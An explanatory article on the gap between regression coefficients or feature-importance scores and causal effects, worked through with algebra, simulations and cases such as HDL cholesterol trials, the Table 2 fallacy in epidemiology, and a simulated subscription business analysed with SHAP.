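# Regression coefficients as guides to intervention: predictive importance versus causal effect

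## What a coefficient measures and what an intervention changes

Linear regression predicts an outcome, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, from a weighted sum of measured features, such as age and blood pressure. A fitting procedure picks the weights, called coefficients, that make the predictions as accurate as possible. *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis* (Allison, 2014) distinguishes two uses of regression, which are finding a good formula for predicting the outcome and learning whether a particular variable affects the outcome, and by how much. People confuse the two when they fit a formula for prediction and then treat the features with the largest weights as the ones to change.

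HDL cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, is a well-studied case. The PREVENT equations of the American Heart Association turn a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability of cardiovascular disease. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, took a hypothetical 50-year-old woman with average values on everything and varied one input at a time. As her HDL goes from 20 to 100 mg/dL, her predicted ten-year risk falls from 3.4% to 0.9%. Total cholesterol, varied from 130 to 320 mg/dL, moves the prediction only between 1.6% and 2.2%. (Total cholesterol includes HDL, so a woman with more HDL and the same total has less of the other kinds. Given how little the total matters, that explains a few tenths of a percentage point.)

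On these numbers HDL looks like the better target, and drug companies spent years trying to raise it. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, review the trials of drugs that block CETP, a protein that carries cholesterol out of HDL particles. Dalcetrapib gave the cleanest test, because it raised HDL by about 25% without changing LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. Its trial randomised 15,871 patients who had recently had an acute coronary syndrome. After a median of 31 months, 8.3% of those on the drug and 8.0% of those on placebo had suffered a major event (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16). Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but the event rates were 12.9% on the drug and 12.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib did reduce major vascular events, by 9%, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol.

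These trials enrolled people who were already ill, whereas doctors use PREVENT on people who are not, and a drug never changes only one thing. Genetic evidence at least partly addresses both problems, because some people inherit variants that raise their HDL for life. According to *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, a rise of one standard deviation in HDL goes with an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.62 in observational data. When the rise comes from genes, the odds ratio is 0.93, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.26 that includes no effect and excludes 0.62. For LDL, the observational odds ratio is 1.54 and the genetic one is 2.13, which supports a causal effect. The review *HDL Cholesterol and Non-Cardiovascular Disease* calls the link between low HDL and heart disease "firmly" established as non-causal. This does not make the PREVENT equations worse predictors, because a woman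 with low HDL is still at higher risk.

### The least-squares weights

A linear predictor has the form

Ŷ = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ

where the X's are the features, Ŷ is the predicted outcome and each β is a coefficient. Using such a formula is a decision about how to predict, as Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, points out, and commits nobody to the belief that the world is linear. The coefficients that minimise the mean squared error are

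β = Cov(X,X)⁻¹ Cov(X,Y)

Here Cov(X,X) is the matrix of variances and covariances among the features, and Cov(X,Y) lists each feature's covariance with the outcome. The formula requires only that no feature be an exact linear combination of the others. The variables need not be normally distributed, and the true relationship need not be linear. The formula uses only covariances, which are symmetric (Cov(X,Y) equals Cov(Y,X)), so the result does not depend on which variable causes which.

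With a single feature, the formula reduces to Cov(X,Y)/Var(X), which Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) rewrites as the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With several uncorrelated features, each coefficient equals the slope from regressing the outcome on that feature alone. When features are correlated, multiplying by the inverse matrix removes the part of each feature that the others linearly predict. A coefficient is therefore the expected difference in the outcome between two cases that differ by one unit in one feature and match on all the other features in the model, so far as a linear formula can capture that difference.

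A coefficient can depend heavily on which other features the regression includes. The same textbook regresses earnings on participation in a job-training programme. The coefficient on participation is about −8,506 with no other features and about +1,068 with a full set of background variables. Both numbers correctly describe the data, but the first compares participants with everyone else, while the second compares them with people whose recorded backgrounds are similar.

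Researchers often describe a coefficient as the change in the outcome from raising one feature by a unit, "holding everything else constant". Shalizi accepts this phrase only in a narrow sense. If we keep drawing cases from the same population and select those with given feature values, the coefficient predicts how the outcome will differ between them. But selecting cases that already have a value is different from giving cases that value. Shalizi imagines recording the top speed of every car in Pittsburgh over a week and how often its owner waxes it. The coefficient on waxing would surely be positive, probably even after adding many other features, though nobody would expect waxing a car to make it faster.

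### Structural equations and the do-operator

Causal inference uses different notation for observing a value and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of the outcome among cases observed to have X = x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its distribution when someone sets X to x from outside. Boston University's lecture notes *Causal Inference I* give the example of hospital visits, which are good grounds for predicting a higher chance of death within the year but a terrible reason to close hospitals.

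Structural equations give the do-operator a mechanical meaning. Each equation states how one variable arises from its immediate causes plus a noise term that stands for all the causes left out. Take a feature X that affects an outcome Y both on its own and through a mediator M:

M = aX + u₁
Y = cX + bM + u₂

*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) describes the intervention do(X = x) as replacing the right-hand side of X's own equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone, so X no longer depends on its previous causes. Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = (c + ab)x + bu₁ + u₂, so increasing x by one unit changes Y by c + ab, the total effect. The direct effect is c, the change that remains when M is also held fixed. The indirect effect is ab, the product of the coefficients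 along the path through M. In larger systems, the indirect effect is the sum of such products over every directed path from X to Y other than the direct arrow.

Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. Three small graphs explain most of what happens when a third variable is added to a regression.

In a **chain**, X → M → Y, X affects Y only through M. Regressing Y on X alone recovers the total effect. Adding M to the model reduces the coefficient on X to zero, because X and Y are unrelated among cases with the same value of M. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) simulates a chain with a total effect of about 1 and warns that an analyst who included the mediator by accident would conclude that X has no influence.

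A **fork**, X ← Z → Y, has a confounder Z in the middle, and here adjustment helps. The Boston University notes simulate daily temperature, ice cream sales and drownings. Each degree Fahrenheit adds 2 units of ice cream sales and 0.1 drownings, plus noise, and ice cream does nothing to drownings. The regression of drownings on sales alone nonetheless has a slope of 0.032, with a p-value near zero. Putting the simulation's true variances into the least-squares formula shows where it comes from. Temperature has a variance of about 133, so the covariance of sales and drownings is 2 × 0.1 × 133, or about 26.7. Sales have a variance of about 758, and the ratio is 0.035. With temperature added as a feature, the two terms that make up the ice cream coefficient cancel exactly, and temperature's coefficient becomes 0.1, its true effect. (The sample estimate for ice cream was −0.007.)

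Confounding can also inflate a real effect. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, a feature has a true effect of 0.65 on a standardised outcome. A common cause has a coefficient of 0.2 on the feature and 0.35 on the outcome. Leaving out the common cause adds 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, raising the feature's coefficient to 0.72.

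For a **collider**, X → C ← Y, the advice reverses. X and Y are independent, and a regression of Y on X correctly gives zero. Adding their common effect C to the regression creates an association between them. Two dice, for example, fall independently, but anyone who knows that they sum to seven and that one shows a two also knows that the other shows a five. Suppose X, Y and a noise term each have variance 1 and C is their sum. Least squares then gives X a coefficient of −0.5 and C a coefficient of +0.5, although neither affects Y.

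Longer paths follow the same rules. Shimokawa defines a path as blocked by a set of adjustment variables if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. Any other path is open and carries association into the coefficient, barring coincidental cancellations.

### Three questions about one feature

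Someone who asks whether a feature "matters" may want to know whether changing it changes the prediction, whether knowing it improves the prediction, or whether changing it changes the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions by defining what it means for a feature to be irrelevant in each sense.

| Question | Kind of irrelevance | Feature Xⱼ is irrelevant when |
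|---|---|---|
| Does changing it change the prediction? | Functional | the prediction formula gives the same value whatever Xⱼ is |
| Does knowing it improve the prediction? | Statistical, marginal | Y is independent of Xⱼ |
| | Statistical, conditional | Y is independent of Xⱼ given all the other features |
| | Risk-based | the best predictor of a chosen type does equally well without Xⱼ |
| Does changing it change the outcome? | Causal | P(Y \| do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x |

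Definitions of a feature's relevance can disagree even when they concern only prediction. If two features are exact copies and the formula averages them, changing one input changes the prediction, but knowing that feature adds nothing once the other is known. If Y is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, each coin is independent of Y, but both together determine it. Similarly, a suppressor, which improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is irrelevant on its own but relevant given that other feature. Risk-based irrelevance also depends on the type of predictor. When Y is the square of X₁ and X₁ is symmetric around zero, a second feature equal to that square adds no information once X₁ is known, but without it a linear predictor can do no better than predicting a constant.

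For a linear predictor fitted by least squares, most of these distinctions disappear. Dropping feature j and refitting raises the mean squared error by βⱼ² times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot linearly explain. So if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, a non-zero coefficient means both that the feature moves the prediction and that a linear predictor does worse without it.

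A feature's coefficient does not establish whether changing the feature would change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues note that in the chain X → M → Y, intervening on X changes Y, but X is conditionally irrelevant once M is among the features. A selection method that keeps only the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all others useless for prediction, would discard X. The opposite happens in one of their simulations, where hidden variables drive the outcome and the measured features are noisy readings of them. Those features are relevant in every sense in the table except the causal one, and the trials suggest roughly the same of HDL.

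### Identical data, different effects

More data would not help, because causal models with different effects can generate the same data. Let X and Y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that the slope of Y on X is 0.8. If X causes Y, with Y = 0.8X + u and a noise variance of 0.36, then raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.8. If instead Y causes X, with X = 0.8Y + u and the same noise variance, the variances, correlation and slope are the same, but intervening on X does not change Y, because the intervention replaces the only equation that links the two variables. If all the variables are Gaussian, the two models have the same joint distribution, so no sample size, held-out test or significance level can distinguish them.

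Hidden common causes widen the range without limit, so a slope of 0.8 is by itself compatible with any effect of X on Y. If Y = τX + u, where τ is the effect of X, and an unmeasured influence gives X and u a covariance of 0.8 − τ, then the slope is τ + (0.8 − τ) = 0.8 for any τ, including negative values. The variance of u can always be chosen so that Y keeps a variance of 1.

Checking the regression's errors does not justify a causal reading either. *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (2022) considers a treatment D with effect τ and an unmeasured variable U that affects the outcome with coefficient β. Among cases that match on the measured covariates, the average of U rises by δ for each unit of D. The regression coefficient on D is then τ + βδ. Because the coefficient already includes βδ, the regression's errors average zero at every combination of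 D and the covariates. This satisfies the zero conditional mean assumption that students learn to look for, but the coefficient is still wrong by βδ as an estimate of the causal effect. The error is harmless for prediction. As Allison observes, a forecaster is not trying to estimate "true" coefficients, and an omitted variable matters only if adding it would improve the forecast.

### When a coefficient equals a total effect

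A coefficient can still be read as the causal effect of its feature on the outcome when three conditions hold. The other features in the model must block every non-causal path between that feature and the outcome, none of them can be a mediator or an effect of the outcome, and the linear form must be correct.

Shimokawa states the graphical part as a corollary for systems of linear structural equations. The coefficient on X equals its total effect if the other features include nothing downstream of X and block every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into X or with a hidden common cause of X. Downstream variables include mediators, which would remove part of the effect from the coefficient, and consequences of the outcome, which would distort it. Whether a given model meets these requirements depends on the graph, which has to come from knowledge of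 how the variables arise.

Randomisation is the exception because, if a coin flip determines X, no arrow points into X and there is no back-door path to block. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal statistical irrelevance and causal irrelevance then coincide, provided that the experiment covers every value of interest and that setting a value has the same result as that value occurring in the data.

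The requirement about functional form matters even without confounding. Shalizi generates unconfounded data in which Y is the square root of X plus a little noise, and fits straight lines to samples drawn from different ranges of X. The slopes differ because the curve rises by about 0.71 per unit around X = 0.5 but by only about 0.32 around X = 2.5. Each line is a fair local approximation, but no single coefficient can give the effect of adding a unit to X, because that effect depends on the starting point.

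All these conditions concern one chosen feature. A simulation in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) regresses Y on a feature X and a control variable Z₁ that blocks X's back-door paths. The coefficient on X, 0.970, is a sound estimate of its effect. The true effect of Z₁ is zero, but its coefficient drops close to that, to −0.016, only when a second control, Z₂, is added to the model. A reader who ranked the features in the first regression by coefficient would have been right about X and wrong about Z₁, and nothing in the output would have shown the difference.

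A whole ranking has a causal meaning only if, for every feature, the other features block all of its back-door paths. Shimokawa shows that each coefficient then equals the part of its feature's effect that does not pass through any other feature in the model. Even then, a feature that affects the outcome entirely through another feature in the model gets a coefficient of zero, however much changing it would change the outcome.

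## Proxies, intermediate causes and consequences of the outcome

The gap between a feature's coefficient and its causal effect depends on where the feature is in the causal graph. When the system is small enough to write down, a few lines of algebra give the size of this gap.

### Proxies and the omitted-variable formula

A barometer reading predicts storms because it tracks air pressure, but moving the needle does not prevent them. If a model omits the true air pressure, the reading gets most of the weight that the pressure would have had. The omitted-variable formula gives the exact amount, and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) derive it in a few steps in *Making sense of sensitivity*.

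Let X be the feature of interest, W the other measured features, and U a variable that nobody measured. The regression an analyst would like to run is

Y = τX + βW + γU + e

but the analyst has to leave out U. Start by regressing X, Y and U on W, and keep the residuals X\*, Y\* and U\*, which are the parts that W does not linearly explain. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing Y\* on X\* gives the same coefficient as regressing Y on X and W together. The coefficient on X without U is therefore

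Cov(X\*, Y\*) / Var(X\*)

The regression with U implies that Y\* = τX\* + γU\* + e, and least squares makes e uncorrelated with X\*. Substituting this into the numerator gives

coefficient without U = τ + γδ, where δ = Cov(X\*, U\*) / Var(X\*)

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate the two factors with a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes towards peace. A sceptic might suspect that people living in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and had different attitudes to begin with. γ is the difference in attitude between people in the centre and people at the edge who match on injury and background. δ is how much more common central homes are among the injured than among otherwise similar people who escaped injury. If either factor is zero, leaving out location does not bias the coefficient on injury. γ can be non-zero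 even if living in the centre has no effect on attitudes, because it measures only an association.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this result Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by Cochran, who credited Ronald Fisher. The formula is algebraic and assumes no statistical model. With several omitted variables, each adds a product γδ. In the job-training data described earlier, the products for the omitted background variables must add up to about −9,574, the gap between the two coefficients on participation.

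For a pure proxy τ is zero, and the whole coefficient is γδ. Take a hidden variable U with variance 1, and let

X = U + noise (variance 0.25)
Y = 2U + 0.5Z + noise

where Z is independent of everything else on the right-hand sides. X has a covariance of 1 with U and a variance of 1.25, so δ is 0.8 and X gets a coefficient of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Z is unrelated to U and keeps its coefficient of 0.5. A ranking by weight puts X first by a factor of more than three, but raising X by one unit does nothing to Y, while raising Z by one unit adds 0.5. Ranking by predictive value is even more lopsided. If Z has variance 1, dropping X from the model raises the mean squared error by 3.2, and dropping Z raises it by only 0.25.

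Measuring the proxy more precisely moves its coefficient further from its causal effect. If the noise in X has a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the coefficient of X rises from 1.6 to 1.9, but its effect is still zero. Only adding U itself to the model would bring the coefficient to zero.

Many features affect the outcome and also act as a proxy for another cause. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates 10,000 workers whose hourly wage is the sum of 2.0 for a college degree, 5.0 per unit of ability, 0.2 per year of experience, 1.0 per unit of a parent's hourly wage, and noise. Ability and the parent's wage both make a degree more likely. With all four features, linear regression recovers the true coefficients and reaches an R² (the share of variance it predicts) of 0.975 on held-out workers. Without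 ability, the R² is 0.968, but the coefficient on the degree is too large because the degree is partly a proxy for ability.

The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the bias from leaving out ability. Under the simulation's settings, graduates have about 0.19 more ability than comparable non-graduates, and each unit of ability adds 5.0 to wages. The degree's coefficient should be about 2 + 5 × 0.19, or roughly 3, which overstates the true effect of 2 by about half. The loss of 0.007 in R² would not cause concern, because most of the variation in wages comes from the parent's wage. The degree accounts for only about 2% of that variation, so even a small omitted influence can badly distort its coefficient.

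More flexible models have the same problem. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula to models in which the other variables enter through arbitrary functions. It replaces the linear residual of X with what remains of X after the best possible prediction from the other features, and the bias again depends on how the omitted variable relates to X and to the outcome. The paper adds that the more of the outcome the measured features explain, the lower the limit on this bias. In the wage example, however, the bias arose even though the model left only 3% of the outcome unexplained.

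### Causes that work through another feature

Consider a chain in which X affects Y only through M:

M = 2X + noise
Y = 3M + noise

If both X and M are in the model, M gets a coefficient of 3 and X gets 0. Yet raising X by one unit raises M by 2 and therefore Y by 6, twice as much as raising M by one unit. If X is hours of practice, M is skill and Y is an exam mark, a student who ranked the variables by coefficient would try to acquire more skill and ignore practice. Selection algorithms remove X from the model.

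The zero coefficient on practice is correct as a direct effect, since practice does not change the mark if skill stays the same. It is misleading only for someone who wants to know how the mark would change if the student practised more, and whose model includes skill.

Leaving M out restores the total effect. X has a direct effect of 0, the omitted M has a coefficient of 3, and M rises by 2 per unit of X, so by the omitted-variable formula the coefficient on X is 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The product γδ was pure error in the proxy example, but here it is the effect itself. Adding the missing variable removes it in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from a coefficient's collapse whether adding a feature removed a bias or an effect.

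The data also cannot show whether X affects M or M affects X. As in the earlier two-variable example, an arrow from M to X can produce the same variances, covariances and coefficients as an arrow from X to M. If the arrow runs from M to X, X has no effect on Y.

If X also has a direct effect, its coefficient can have the opposite sign from its total effect. With Y = 3M − X + noise, the coefficient on X is −1, but the total effect is 5, because X also raises Y by 6 through M. Someone who lowered X to raise Y, because the coefficient is negative, would lower Y instead.

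Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) point out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Suppose that the noise in M has variance 1 in the original chain, and that the model replaces M with a test score T, which equals M plus noise of variance 1. The coefficient on X falls from 6 to 3, half of X's effect, even though M is not in the model. T gets a coefficient of 1.5, although raising someone's test score does not change Y.

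Matters get worse when a hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Let

M = 2X + U + noise
Y = 3M + 2U + noise

where X, U and the noise in M are independent, each with variance 1. X still affects Y only through M, and its total effect is still 6. But among cases with the same M, those with a higher X tend to have a lower U, because M needed less help from U to reach its value. The regression of Y on X and M gives M a coefficient of 4 and X a coefficient of −2. The −2 is wrong as a total effect and also as a direct effect, which is zero.

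Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known case that probably has this structure. Babies of mothers who smoke have higher mortality than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke have lower mortality. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects, malnutrition and other conditions that may be much more dangerous. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is small for some other reason, so comparing babies of equal weight can make smoking look protective.

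### Consequences of the outcome

A feature can also predict the outcome because the outcome causes it. Let

Y = X + noise (variance 1)
S = Y + noise (variance 0.25)

Given X, the only uncertain part of Y is its noise term. Subtracting X from S leaves that noise term plus S's own noise, with a total variance of 1.25, of which Y's noise contributes 1. The best estimate of Y's noise is therefore 0.8 × (S − X), and the best predictor of Y is

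Ŷ = X + 0.8(S − X) = 0.2X + 0.8S

X has an effect of 1 on Y but gets a weight of 0.2, while S has no effect on Y and gets a weight of 0.8. Including S still improves prediction, cutting the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. Suppose Y is the size of an unseen tumour and S is a marker that the tumour releases into the blood. A doctor would be wrong to ignore S when estimating the tumour's size, but also wrong to expect a drug that clears the marker from the blood to shrink the tumour.

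The more closely S tracks the outcome, the smaller the coefficients on the causes become. With a noise variance of 0.05 in S, the coefficients are roughly 0.05 for X and 0.95 for S. If Y had several causes, including S would shrink all their coefficients by the same factor, so they would keep their order but rank below S. A feature with no effect would keep a coefficient of zero. Cinelli and colleagues note that a regression that adjusts for a consequence of the outcome can therefore still validly test whether an effect is exactly zero, even though its estimate of the effect's size is biased.

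This holds only if X influences S solely through Y. Suppose X also affects S directly, as when a drug changes the blood marker as well as the tumour, so that S = Y + X + noise. The same steps then give Ŷ = −0.6X + 0.8S, so X has a negative coefficient even though each unit of X raises Y by one.

Leaving S out of the model does not always solve the problem, because S may have determined who entered the data. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from economic history. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, the average height of men appears to have fallen while childhood nutrition and the economy improved. Many of the measurements come from soldiers and prisoners. If taller men had better opportunities elsewhere, height affected who enlisted, so an analysis of enlisted men already adjusts for enlistment, a consequence of the outcome.

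Excluding features recorded after the outcome removes the obvious consequences of the outcome, but not all of them. Weight loss recorded a year before a cancer diagnosis may still be a consequence of the cancer.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in a first table and list the coefficients of a regression in a second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading every row of that second table in the same way. Their main example is a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking affect both the chance of infection and the risk of stroke, so the model includes them:

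log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·Smoking + β₃·Age

Suppose first that the causal graph has no hidden variables. Age affects smoking, HIV and stroke; smoking affects HIV and stroke; and HIV affects stroke. Even if the model is exactly right, its three coefficients measure different kinds of effect. β₁ is the total effect of HIV, because nothing in the model lies between HIV and stroke. β₂ is only the direct effect of smoking, because smoking also affects stroke through HIV, which the model holds fixed. β₃ is the effect of ageing with both smoking and HIV held fixed.

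The usefulness of a direct effect depends on whether anyone could bring about the change it describes. Westreich and Greenland point out that the direct effect of age requires keeping people's smoking and HIV status constant as they grow older. Keeping smokers smoking would be unethical, since a doctor should encourage them to quit, and keeping everyone without HIV uninfected would be infeasible, because some will continue to take risks.

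If an unmeasured variable U affects smoking and stroke, and affects HIV only through smoking, β₁ is still the total effect of HIV, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every back-door path. β₂ is no longer an effect of smoking, because it also includes the influence of U.

The coefficient on age is also wrong, although U is unrelated to age. Smoking is a common effect of age and U, so adjusting for it makes the two associated. If people tend to smoke more as they get older, an older person who smokes no more than a younger one probably has less of whatever else leads to smoking. In a linear example, suppose smoking is the sum of age, U and noise, each with variance 1, and age, smoking and U each have a direct effect of 1 on stroke risk. A model without U gives smoking a coefficient of 1.5 and age a coefficient of 0.5, although their direct effects are equal. Dropping smoking from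 the model would not be an option for the HIV study, because it would make the coefficient on HIV wrong.

The same objection applies to claims about who benefits most from an intervention. Researchers often multiply two features and add the product to the model to see, for example, whether HIV raises the risk of stroke more among smokers. Even with U unmeasured, the model can correctly describe how the effect of HIV differs between smokers and non-smokers. But U may cause this difference, and then persuading people to quit would not change how much HIV raises their risk of stroke.

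A single regression model cannot solve this problem. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that one model applies the same adjustment to every variable, whereas different variables need different adjustments. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the makers of the causal-graph tool DAGitty, concludes that an analyst can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect. This rule of thumb fails when the features do not affect one another and nothing confounds them.

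The fallacy is common. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* counted the papers in two management journals from January 2015 to mid-2020 that drew conclusions from the coefficients of control variables, which researchers include only to isolate the effect of something else. In one journal, 218 of the 468 papers that used regression models did this, and in the other, 122 of 256 did. It also reports that reviewers had sometimes asked its authors to interpret such coefficients in their own work.

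The simulation in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, described earlier, shows how wrong these conclusions can be. When the second control variable is omitted, the first gets a coefficient of 0.541, although its true effect is zero. The omitted-variable formula predicts 0.5, because the missing control has a coefficient of 1 and rises by half a unit for each unit of the first.

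Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the OpenSAFELY Collaborative used the health records of 17 million adult NHS patients in Britain to find factors associated with dying of COVID-19 in hospital. It reported the adjusted hazard ratios together and wrote of "a slight protective effect" in current smokers. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020), in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, objected that this result could come from uncontrolled confounding, adjusting for too much, or adjusting for a collider, and that people on Twitter were already reading it as causal. For instance, adjusting for chronic lung disease removes from the smoking estimate any harm that smoking does by causing lung disease. In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, the researchers replied that their analysis was descriptive and that causal studies should follow. This is a fair defence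 of the analysis, but a weaker defence of the word "protective", which suggests a causal effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to print the other coefficients. The control-variable paper recommends omitting them or moving them to an appendix, and *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, also considers them not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland also suggest limiting the table to the main exposure, but they note that the other estimates can be useful. For example, someone studying HIV and stroke without data on smoking could use a published estimate of smoking's direct effect to assess how much the missing data might bias the result. Printing each coefficient with a note on what kind of effect it estimates would keep the estimates available while helping to prevent misreading, but it requires the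 researchers to commit to a causal graph.

### Risk factors for preterm birth

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, measured how much the fallacy matters in data on 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012. The outcome was birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy, and the main exposure was preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. They first fitted one model with preeclampsia, previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education, adjusted for her age, race, smoking and body mass index. They then fitted a separate model for each of the other three features, using the adjustments required by their causal graph.

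| Feature | Risk ratio in the single model | Risk ratio in its own model | What the single model estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | (same model) | total effect |
| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 | 3.91 | direct effect, without the part that passes through preeclampsia |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | 1.15 | direct effect, confounded by drug abuse |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 | total effect |

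Removing preeclampsia from the model raises the risk ratio for previous preterm birth by 10%, because preeclampsia mediates part of previous preterm birth's effect. The risk ratio for education barely changes, because education does not affect preeclampsia in the assumed graph. The model that includes both preeclampsia and education therefore estimates the total effect of each, contrary to DAGitty's rule of thumb.

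The ratio for alcohol abuse changes the most, falling from 1.49 in the single model to 1.15 in its separate model. Bandoli and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 23%, but the excess risk falls by more than two-thirds, from 49% to 15%. The fall came from adjusting for drug abuse. Removing preeclampsia from the model would, by itself, have made the estimate worse by raising it to 1.61. In the single model, alcohol abuse looks clearly more important than low education, but in the separate models their ratios are 1.15 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.22) and 1.13 (1.12 to 1.14), which are too close to rank.

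The order of the top two features does not change, so a reader who took the single model at face value would have made only one serious mistake. Bandoli and colleagues call the changes modest and warn that they could be much larger with other exposures and outcomes. They also stress that the corrected figures depend on the assumed graph. For example, an earlier case of preeclampsia may have caused the previous preterm birth and share causes with the current one, which would confound even the 3.91. Hospital records often understate alcohol use. Because the records did not show when preeclampsia was diagnosed, the exposed group also includes women diagnosed after 37 weeks, when preterm birth was no longer possible.

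A feature may be impossible to change even when its total effect is estimated correctly. Previous preterm birth has the second-largest ratio in the table, but doctors cannot change it. Knowing about it can only help them identify women who need closer attention.

### A simulated subscription business

Companies make the same mistake when they use a model built to forecast customer behaviour to decide how to change that behaviour. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation for SHAP, a tool that divides each of a model's predictions into contributions from the individual features. They simulate a company that wants more customers to renew their subscriptions. Because the data come from known equations, they can compare each feature's SHAP contributions with the effect of changing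 that feature.

They generate 10,000 customers and train XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict renewal from eight features. The features leave out how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into. SHAP ranks the discount offered, the advertising money spent on the customer, and the number of bugs reported as the three most important features. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the model gets the direction of the other's effect wrong.

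| Feature | True effect on renewal | Relationship in the model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | none | positive | proxy for the need for the product, which is unmeasured |
| Discount | small, positive | negative | salespeople offer larger discounts to customers with less need |
| Advertising | none | positive | summarises usage and recent upgrades, which do matter |
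| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small | the number of interactions carries part of the effect |
| Economy | positive | about right | independent of the other causes |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. They are also more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one slightly reduces it, but need has a much stronger effect. For discounts, the omitted-variable formula explains the reversed sign. Need raises renewal, so γ is positive. Customers with larger discounts have less need, so δ is negative. The term γδ is therefore negative, and it outweighs the small benefit of the discount.

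Advertising differs because both of its causes, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, are in the model. In the proxy example above, adding U brought the coefficient on X down to zero. XGBoost, however, is built to favor simple models, and advertising combines much of the information from the other two features in a single number, so the model can still rely on it. Ordinary linear regression would probably also give advertising a misleading coefficient. In the simulation, the benefit of an upgrade fades quickly and then levels off, which a straight line cannot follow. The line fits worst for customers with very recent upgrades, and advertising jumps for those same customers.

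This is also the mistake a company would be least likely to notice. Adding bugs to a product is obviously a bad way to keep customers, but it sounds reasonable that more advertising leads to more renewals, and the company might discover otherwise only after spending the money.

Sales calls are an upstream cause, like X in the chain above. The simulation turns a weighted sum of influences into a probability of renewal. One more call adds 0.005 to that sum directly, 0.015 by adding an interaction, and 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Other indirect effects are much smaller, so about an eighth of the total effect is direct. When Dillon and colleagues train a model on sales calls alone, its estimate comes much closer to the true effect.

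The estimate for the economy is roughly correct because the simulation draws that variable independently of everything else that affects renewal. Few features in real data have this independence unless an experiment creates it.

Dillon and colleagues also try double machine learning, which predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features and then relates the two sets of residuals, similar to those in the omitted-variable derivation. It correctly finds no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). It still estimates a large negative effect for discounts, because no method of this kind can adjust for an unmeasured need.

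These errors arise even though SHAP's calculations are correct. SHAP describes how the model's prediction depends on its inputs, and the model does predict more renewals for customers who report more bugs. For a linear predictor, the standard SHAP score of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In the proxy example, a case whose X is one unit above average would get a score of 1.6 for X. This is the correct contribution to the prediction, but raising X by one unit would not change Y.

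## Large weights on features unrelated to the outcome

Proxies, mediators and consequences of the outcome normally correlate with it, so checking such a feature on its own would show a relationship. A suppressor has no correlation with the outcome, but it can still get one of the largest weights in the model.

Suppose a weighbridge weighs each lorry twice, loaded and empty. If s is the weight of the cargo and d the weight of the lorry, the two readings are

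x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The cargo's weight s is x₁ − x₂, so its best linear predictor has coefficients of 1 and −1. If heavy lorries carry no more cargo than light ones, the empty weight x₂ is useless by itself for predicting s. It has a coefficient of −1 because subtracting it removes the lorry's own weight from x₁.

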